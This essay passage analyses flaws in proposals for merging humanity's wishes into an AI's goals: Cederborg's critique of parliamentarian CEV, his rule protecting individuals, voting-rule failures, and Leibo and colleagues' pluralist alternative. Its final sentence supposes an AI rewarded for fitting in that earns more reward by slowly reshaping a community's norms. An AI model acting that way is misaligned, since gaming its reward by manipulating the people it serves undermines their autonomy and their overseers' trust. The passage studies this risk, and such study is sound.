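People can also lose their say even when nobody changes their preferences. The version of CEV that Yudkowsky described on Arbital in 2016 handles disagreement with a parliament in which each delegate represents an extrapolated human being. Bostrom had proposed a parliament in 2009 for a single person torn between moral theories. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) calls Yudkowsky's design parliamentarian CEV (PCEV) and argues that it gives extra power to people who value harming others.

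The delegates must negotiate and vote as if a lottery would pick one vote to decide the outcome. A proposal with 1% of the votes would then have a 1% chance of winning. No lottery takes place, but acting as if one will forces large groups to bargain with small ones, because even a small group seems to have some chance of getting its way.

To isolate the problem, Cederborg assumes that extrapolation works perfectly and that each delegate represents its person's interests exactly. The delegates vote once, on which AI should succeed this one, because a series of separate votes could lead the parliament to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A few fanatics sincerely believe that everybody else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They would accept a lesser punishment if it were much more likely.

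The table gives invented ratings for a world of 99 ordinary people and one fanatic.

| Outcome | Each ordinary person | The fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| A good future for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment of the 99 | −50 | 20 |
| Maximum punishment of the 99 | −10,000 | 100 |
| No deal: 99% chance of the good future, 1% chance of maximum punishment | −99.01 | 1 |

The negotiation could then go as follows:

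1. The fanatic's delegate intends to vote for maximum punishment, because even a 1% chance of it is worth something to the fanatic.
2. The other delegates have to treat that vote as a real 1% chance. This makes their expected rating 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10,000), or −99.01.
3. Lesser punishment is terrible for them at −50, but it is better than −99.01, so they offer to vote for it.
4. The fanatic's delegate accepts, since 20 is better than 1.
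5. Everyone votes for lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

The 99 give in to a threat that depends entirely on a lottery that never happens. Cederborg adds that almost nothing limits how bad the lesser punishment can be, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In his example, the AI creates vast numbers of minds for each heretic to care about, and then tortures them.

The ratings show only that both sides prefer this deal to no deal. Both would also prefer a future that ordinary people rated 0 and the fanatic rated 2 to no deal, so which deal they reached would depend on the bargaining rule. But the fanatic's bargaining power grows with the harm he wants. If ordinary people rated his favourite punishment at only −10, no deal would still be worth 0.89 to each of them, and they would give up at most 0.11 to avoid it.

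Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note on the Arbital page. In his version, 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% expect a lottery, their expected value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand the entire future in return for doing no harm. He called this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

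People can gain from this rule without wanting hell. Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd wants to end suffering, while Jeff would want meat eaters punished if they still ate meat after learning all the facts. The two may sound the same in a debate, but Jeff would have much more power in the parliament. The rule also gives people a reason to become like Jeff before the extrapolation begins. Faking a grudge wouldn't give them more power, but deliberately cultivating one until it was sincere and survived reflection would.

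### A rule about Steve

Cederborg traces the problem to the way the AI adopts preferences about an ordinary person, whom he calls Steve. Billions of other people decide what the AI will want for Steve, and his own vote hardly matters. Cederborg proposes to modify the parliament so that it counts a preference about Steve only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The preference is concern for Steve's well-being.
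- Steve would approve of the AI's counting it.

The same rule protects everyone else the AI extrapolates. In the example, the fanatic's wish to punish the 99 is not concern for their well-being, and they wouldn't approve of the AI counting it. So the fanatic's delegate has no reason to vote for maximum punishment, and the other delegates don't have to make concessions to him to prevent it.

This gives Steve no special privileges, because everybody gets the same protection. Fanatics do lose something, because they consider an AI that leaves heretics unpunished a moral abomination. Cederborg accepts this and doesn't claim that his argument would convince someone who wants to hurt people.

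### Narrow majorities and single-minded voters

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) discusses other ways to merge people's wishes, including those that satisfy the Condorcet criterion from voting theory. Under this criterion, an option that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote must win. Suppose 51% of extrapolated people agree about everything and mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any AI that follows the criterion will do this, even though the majority barely cares and the minority cares enormously, because a one-to-one vote counts only how many people prefer each option.

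In ordinary politics, the majority would probably not persecute 49% of the population, because doing so could start a civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the persecution without burdening or endangering the majority. The case is less damaging to the 2004 version of CEV, which takes account of how strongly people feel. But it shows why designers can't fix the parliament just by removing the imaginary lottery, since a solid majority of any size would then have no reason to negotiate.

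An AI could account for how strongly people feel by adding up everyone's ratings, but it would first have to put the ratings on a common scale. One proposal adjusts the scales so that each person's ratings have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread around their average. Cederborg argues that this would give complete control to anyone who wanted exactly one outcome and considered all others equally worthless.

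A made-up example shows why. Suppose there are N possible outcomes. The single-minded voter rates one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the standard deviation of his ratings (the square root of the variance) is about 1/√N. Rescaling his ratings to give them a standard deviation of 1 widens the gap between his favourite and everything else to about √N. An ordinary person who rates half the outcomes near 1 and half near 0 has a standard deviation of about ½, so the gap between her two groups grows to only about 2.

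With 10²¹ outcomes, the single-minded voter's gap is about 32 billion. Eight billion ordinary people with a gap of 2 each have a combined gap of 16 billion, so his favourite outcome wins even if all of them consider it the worst possible one. An AI choosing among successor AIs, or among ways to reorganise the world, would have far more than 10²¹ options. As with grudges in the parliament, this rewards people for narrowing their desires before the AI measures them.

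Another repair would let the parliament consider only Pareto improvements, meaning changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. This would rule out the fanatics' punishments, but Cederborg argues that it would rule out everything else too, because among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse by somebody's standards.

He concludes that no AI can both do what a group wants and give each person meaningful influence over the preferences it adopts about them. His example is Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everybody else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. They all feel equally strongly, nobody has any view about personal autonomy, and everyone agrees that the group wants the knuckle cracking to stop. The AI has to change Dave to do what the group wants, but it has to leave him alone to give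 him a say over preferences about himself.

The example proves a conflict between these two descriptions, but a practical design could still combine them, for example by having the AI follow the group on everything except matters that each person controls. Cederborg would say that such an AI no longer simply does what the group wants, and many people would be happy to give up that description. Dave's case also connects having a say with influence, because his lack of say over what the AI wants for him puts him at risk of having his preferences changed.

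### How well the rule protects Steve

Cederborg calls influence over preferences about oneself necessary but not sufficient for safety. The rule about Steve also leaves much to interpretation, because many wishes are about several people at once. The rule would probably exclude a neighbour's wish that Steve stop using his motorboat, but count the same wish if she said she wanted a quiet lake. If Steve likes hitting people, his victim's wish that someone restrain him is about Steve and doesn't come from concern for his welfare, so the AI would have to ignore it unless it treated it as a wish about the victim's own safety.

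Fanatics could use the same ambiguity. When a commenter suggested deleting the heretics from the fanatics' memories, Cederborg replied that the fanatics' hatred wasn't personal. They believe that an AI is unethical if it lets heretics go unpunished. A lawyer for the fanatics might therefore say their wish is about what kind of AI should exist, not about Steve. Cederborg expects common-sense readings of the rule to exclude such wishes, and most people would probably agree.

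Minds that don't exist yet are harder to protect. The rule protects the people the AI extrapolates, but a fanatic may want the AI to create new heretics and punish them for their own sins. This wish isn't about Steve or any other existing person, so the rule as written doesn't clearly exclude it. If Steve cares about what happens to such minds, the fanatic's delegate can threaten him again. Extending the rule to everyone the AI might create would close this gap, but the designers would then have to decide which possible minds count.

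The well-being condition is also easy to satisfy. It doesn't require Steve's approval, so it could count a missionary's sincere wish to change Steve's religion for Steve's own good. If Dave's neighbours believed that cracking his knuckles would damage his joints, they could have him changed out of concern for his health. Even a fanatic might say that punishment purifies the soul. An AI could correct mistakes about joints, but people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what makes a life go well.

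The rule could drop this condition and count only preferences that Steve would approve of. Then he could refuse help he didn't want. But Yudkowsky's baby might never approve of anyone's wish that it grow up, and a person with severe dementia might be unable to approve of being cared for. Some judgement of their well-being seems necessary, and someone else has to make it.

Steve's approval can also change. If the AI counts approval he gives after it has influenced him, it can gain more freedom by teaching him to approve. Counting only the approval he gives at a fixed date has the same difficulties as any endorsement test. Joint extrapolation adds another danger, because a Steve who grows up for centuries among people who think he deserves punishment might come to agree with them. Asking the present Steve avoids this, but he may be wrong about many of the things extrapolation was supposed to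 correct.

The rule protects Steve himself much better than it protects what he cares about, so other delegates could also pressure him without expressing any preference about him. For example, if he loves a certain forest, a fanatic who wants it gone could offer to spare it if Steve approves a mild punishment.

### Replies to Cederborg

Some readers doubted that anyone would remain a fanatic after extrapolation. One argued that people who advocate eternal torture are confused and would stop on reflection, and that true fanatics would be too rare to matter. If extrapolation removed all such wishes, the threat in the example would disappear. Rarity alone is less reassuring, because a sufficiently terrible threat can make up for a small number of votes. Cederborg also replied that the parliament would still favour whoever most wanted to hurt others, even in a group with no religious fanatics.

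The same reader suggested excluding fanatics, since their preferences seem objectively bad. People might then fight over whom else to exclude, although the reader thought fanatics were unpopular enough to make this exception safe. Excluding them would not fully answer Cederborg's objection, because Steve would still have no control over what the remaining billions made the AI want for him.

Others thought the design already protected against threats, or could be made to. One commenter argued that under a well-designed CEV, nobody should gain from trying to harm others, and that limiting how bad an outcome can be rated would also help. In the table, limiting the worst rating to −10 would remove nearly all of the fanatic's power. But the AI would then treat every fate worse than −10 as equally bad, so Steve's delegate could no longer object more strongly to the worst ones.

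Another reply was that states with large armies would never agree to a parliament that gave them less than they could take by force. Cederborg agreed that PCEV had no political chance now that people knew about its flaw. He was more worried that the flaw had gone unnoticed for years, since another attractive proposal might have a flaw that nobody finds in time.

A commenter on the 2025 post argued that builders of the first very capable AIs would rather make them follow instructions than pursue the values of all humanity, partly because the builders would want the AIs to serve their own goals. This seems likely, but Cederborg replied that it may only delay the question. Yudkowsky recommends a limited AI before any attempt at CEV, and whoever controls the limited AI may later have to choose a target for a more powerful one. The commenter agreed with nearly all of this. Cederborg later added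 that those in control could not simply ask the limited AI for the right way to merge everyone's wishes, because there is no right way.

### Whether humanity has a will to extrapolate

Cederborg's last point distinguishes humanity from Fred. If a procedure changes nothing about Fred, the result is still a person who wants things and can object to a bad extrapolation of himself. Applied to humanity, the same procedure leaves eight billion people who disagree, including about how to settle disagreements. They have no single will that could object to the result until someone chooses a method for settling their disagreements. Depending on the method, control goes to a 51% majority, the cruellest minority, or a man who wants exactly one thing.

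An AI therefore can't learn humanity's volition just by gathering evidence about it as if it were a hidden fact. It could learn what each person wants, but the designers would still have to supply the rule for combining those wants. Cederborg thinks people overlook this because they imagine that humanity would protest if the AI hurt individuals. He compares them to someone who assumes that an AI has misunderstood a man named Gregg if following his wishes kills his cells. But Gregg may want to live on as a computer program, and his cells' survival was never part of what he wanted.

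In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the search for a shared target for a different reason. They think much of AI alignment relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would eventually agree. Under this axiom, present disagreements are mistakes that better thinking would remove, and CEV is an attempt to find what lies beneath them. They compare the axiom to Euclid's claim about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry, and choose to assume instead that moral disagreement will last.

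Leibo and colleagues point to disagreements that persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This evidence makes convergence doubtful but doesn't rule it out, because nobody has observed people under anything like the conditions that extrapolation assumes. CEV also doesn't need everyone to converge. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that careful versions treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, but object that these versions still give an imagined, idealised humanity authority over the actual one.

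*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, applies this criticism to Yudkowsky's story about the terrorists. In its reading, the fundamentalists and the atheist accept each other's arguments and discover a single shared volition. The paper doesn't find this a useful way to think about alignment, and says people actually have the detailed moralities of their own cultures.

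Leibo and colleagues would ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. Courts, traffic laws and habits of compromise let people cooperate without sharing deep values, and many people follow rules they dislike because they accept the procedure behind them or fear the penalty. Under this proposal, AI systems would follow the norms of the community they work in and adapt as those norms change. Communities would customise the systems, and many overlapping authorities would govern them. *Position* takes a partly similar approach. It sets fixed minimum standards and leaves room for different values above them, without predicting humanity's final values.

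This approach gives an AI less reason to make all of humanity alike, because it doesn't have to wait for global agreement. It also protects Steve less than Cederborg's rule does. Leibo and colleagues point out that groups often make legitimate demands on outsiders, as when an indigenous community requires a developer to respect its traditional system of land ownership. They want institutions to manage such demands, whereas Cederborg's rule might exclude the community's demand because it is a preference about the developer.

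An AI that keeps adapting to a community's norms will also help shape them, because its users will talk to it every day. If designers reward it for fitting in, it can earn more reward by learning the local norms or by slowly making the community easier to fit in with.
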